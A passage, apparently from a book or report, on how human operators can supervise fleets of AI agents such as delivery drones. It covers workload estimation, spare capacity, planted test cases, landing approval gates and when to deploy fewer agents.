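The software in Aricò and colleagues' experiment distinguished easy from hard traffic with an average accuracy of 75% in the practice data. At that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms if overload were rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded 3% of the time, as the OFFSET commanders appeared to be, and the software is right 75% of the time in either state. In 1,000 readings, it would detect about 22 of the 30 overloaded moments and raise about 240 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

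Aricò and colleagues averaged the signal over 30 seconds, which should reduce such errors but makes the system slower to react. A drone that descends into a crowd in 15 seconds would reach the ground before the average fully reflected the change in the signal.

How the system responds to an alarm also matters. Hiding aircraft that will never enter a controller's area is fairly safe. But if a drone company's software hid every drone that had not reported a problem, the third drone would disappear from the map just when the operator was busiest.

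Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating workload from the conditions of the job instead of measuring the operator. Their example is a technician on a submarine who has to track nearby ships and also watch for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The system would use data the submarine already records. It would treat the workload as high if, for example, there were more than 15 ships or other contacts to track, or if the submarine had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour.

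When the workload is high, the system would keep low-priority alerts away from the technician. It could handle an alert alone and log it, have the technician check only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, or have the technician do a full review. If the submarine can communicate, the system could also pass the alert to a team on shore. Because it would use a separate estimate of the chance of an attack, the system would request help more readily when the submarine is connected to the outside world, even if the technician is busy.

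Conklin and colleagues recognise that the technician might come to trust the automation too much. They therefore propose that the system record every alert it handles alone and regularly send the technician some cases it would otherwise handle itself. They have not tested the proposal, and they describe the link between the submarine's surroundings and the technician's mistakes as a hypothesis.

This method measures the demands of the job, not the strain on the person, so it would not detect that someone was inexperienced or had slept badly. But a drone company could use a simple version immediately. The software could treat an operator with two open requests as busy, without needing electrodes or a thirty-second delay.

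Counting an operator's open requests is also less intrusive than monitoring their attention, because the count reveals much less about them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that attention monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. A company might even take low readings as a reason to give someone more drones. It could reduce the danger by deleting the readings after each shift and agreeing not to use them in appraisals.

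Simpler behavioural measures can mislead too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many. Staff who know about this check can leave a request open while they do something else, which would improve the figures without anyone reading more carefully.

### Spare capacity and a second person

Operators need some free time to notice problems that no request mentions, but employers can easily mistake that time for waste. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, shows why through an experiment in which 48 people used simulated robots to search for explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. In the harder version, they had 14 robots and also had to answer a commander's questions.

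In that version, each person in a pair answered 42% more of the questions than a person working alone, and felt less time pressure. But a pair found only about 30 mines on average, compared with 28 for a person working alone, so counting only mines would suggest that the second person had contributed almost nothing. The benefit appeared in the side task, which is also where an operator would have a chance to notice a crowd.

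The pairs were couples or friends, and the mines became harder to find as the search went on, which limited how much a second person could add. Whetten and colleagues therefore used a simulation to explore the effect of spare time. In it, a robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and falls while it works alone, so an operator with spare time can return to a robot before its performance has fallen far. The team did best when about half of the operator's capacity was free, which means five robots for someone with a fan-out of ten.

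The exact share depends on the assumptions, and the simulation left out human error and the effects of switching between robots. Still, it gives employers a reason to leave spare capacity, even if they care only about output. Two operators with five robots each did better than one with ten, even when having to communicate reduced the pair's performance by a fifth.

A second person can be especially useful for slow ethical decisions. In the earlier queue example, where one request in 20 needed five minutes of ethical thought, the mean wait was 162 seconds. If a colleague took those requests, the same formula gives a mean wait of about 14 seconds for routine requests and 50 seconds for ethical ones. The colleague would be busy a quarter of the time, so they could serve two such operators, but the mean wait for ethical requests would then rise to about 150 seconds.

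These figures hold only if the operator can recognise an ethical request and pass it on instantly. In practice, briefing the colleague takes time, but the operator can see that a question needs more thought without settling it. A button marked "someone should look at this" might also make operators more willing to notice such questions, because raising one would no longer take them five minutes. This is plausible given how hurry affected Darley and Batson's students, but nobody appears to have tested it with people who supervise agents.

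Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work. A colleague whose bonus depends on the number of deliveries would be a poor choice to decide whether a landing is too dangerous.

They also recommend breaks, shared shifts and rotation between tasks, including periods of work without AI so that people keep their skills. In Turan's model, with a capacity of 25, bringing in a fresh reviewer after every 25 requests would catch every danger that is escalated. Real people make mistakes even when rested, and they need time to work out what is happening when they take over, so a drone company should change operators at a quiet moment and let the two overlap for a few minutes.

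### Planted test cases

An employer can check whether operators are still paying attention by giving them problems with known answers. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries* and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. For a drone operator, the test could be a recorded picture of a landing site with people on it. For someone who reviews job applications, it could be a shortlist from which the software has removed everyone who took time off to care for children.

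Such tests show more directly than brain signals or review times whether the operator catches the problem. They may also improve attention, since Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. However, an employer could hardly plant enough tests to make dangerous cases common.

An employer can learn little about one operator from a few tests. If an operator catches the problem in 16 of 20 tests, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. That range is too wide to tell whether the operator is more tired this afternoon than this morning. The employer would learn more by combining results from many operators to compare, for example, fleets of four and eight drones.

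The tests also need to resemble the problems that operators might miss. If the tests contain only obvious crowds, operators may become good at spotting those and still overlook a child behind a parked car. Operators may also learn to recognise tests, or mistake a real emergency for one. The software should therefore treat every refusal as real until it has made the situation safe, and only then reveal whether the situation was a test.

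Employers will be tempted to punish individuals for their test results. Punishment would give operators a reason to refuse anything doubtful, which would raise their scores but fill the queue. If many operators miss the same test under the same workload, the employer should look at the workload first.

### What would have caught the third drone?

Several of these designs would not have helped the operator in the opening example. The third drone had reported no problem, so there was nothing to escalate. A coordinating agent would have classed the delivery as on schedule. Brain sensors might have detected that the operator was busy, but too late to help, and they could not have detected the people standing under a drone.

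The most important change would be to make each landing wait for approval, because landing is the one part of the flight that could injure someone. In the terms introduced at the beginning, the company would replace a switch with a gate. The drone would stop thirty metres above the ground and hover until someone had looked at a live picture of the landing site. If the operator was distracted, the parcel would be late, but nobody would get hurt.

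The request should show the picture and the question "Is anyone below?" instead of an address and an "Approve" button. It should not suggest an answer. If the drone can detect people, it should not land when it finds any. It should not show a green tick when it finds none, because the operator might trust the tick and not look.

The operator also needs enough time. If the eight drones make 32 landings an hour and each picture takes 10 seconds to check, the checks would take up about 9% of the operator's time. Another 24 requests an hour from the drones, at 40 seconds each, would bring the total to about 36%, which leaves a good deal of time to watch the map.

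On the day of the street party, the third drone would have reached its hovering point while the operator was reading about the lost satellite signal. The operator would have taken up to 80 seconds to resolve both earlier requests, then opened the picture, seen the crowd and sent the drone elsewhere. The company would have to include enough battery for about a minute and a half of hovering in every flight plan. When requests were already open, the software could also hold other drones at the depot so that they did not all end up hovering.

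This combination would probably have caught the third drone. An operator would see about 250 landing pictures in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them showing an empty space, and after a few weeks people tend to approve such requests without looking. The company could use planted pictures to check whether this was happening, and the crowd detector might catch some of what the operator missed. If the detector missed 20% of crowds and the operator missed 30%, together they would miss 6% if their mistakes were unrelated, but darkness or an awning over the pavement could fool both.

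It would also do little for an operator who has to decide whether to land a drone with a failing battery on a busy road or in a schoolyard, because the drone can't hover while the operator thinks. The company would have to choose safe emergency landing sites before the flight and keep drones within reach of them.

### When to use fewer agents, or none

Reducing the number of agents is the simplest way to give an operator more time for each, and it works when the problem is that decisions are waiting for review. Suppose software screens 400 job applications a day and a fair review of each takes five minutes, or more than 33 hours in total. One person who spends 70% of an eight-hour day reviewing can finish about 67 applications, so the employer needs six reviewers. If the employer will pay for only one, it should not claim that a person reviews every application. That reviewer might do more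 good by studying a sample and looking for unfair patterns across the whole list, but the software would then have to be reliable enough to make most decisions alone.

Sometimes an operator doesn't have enough time to supervise even one agent. If harm follows fifteen seconds after the first visible sign of danger, and a person needs twenty seconds to notice, understand and act, then cutting the fleet from eight drones to one does not solve the problem. The Patriot crews had one weapon system each and still had only about a minute to identify an aircraft. In such cases the designer can slow the agent down, make it wait for approval, or show that it is safe enough without a person. If none of these is possible and a mistake could kill or seriously wrong someone, there is a strong case for not using the agent.

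Using fewer agents also has drawbacks, which sometimes fall on the people the operator is supposed to protect. After the storm, a city with only one repair van would have left 26 homes without heating instead of eight. If a hospital stopped using software to rank patients, some might wait longer for a nurse. When delay does serious harm, hiring more operators may be better than withdrawing agents. But it is hard to justify running a fleet that nobody can supervise properly just to keep parcels on time.

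Before launch, a company can test operators by having them supervise the planned number of agents in a realistic simulation, with simultaneous failures and planted ethical problems that set off no alarm. If the operators miss too many problems, the company can reduce the number of agents and test again. If they still miss too many with a single agent, the company cannot count on the operator as a safeguard and should not launch unless the agent is safe enough without one.
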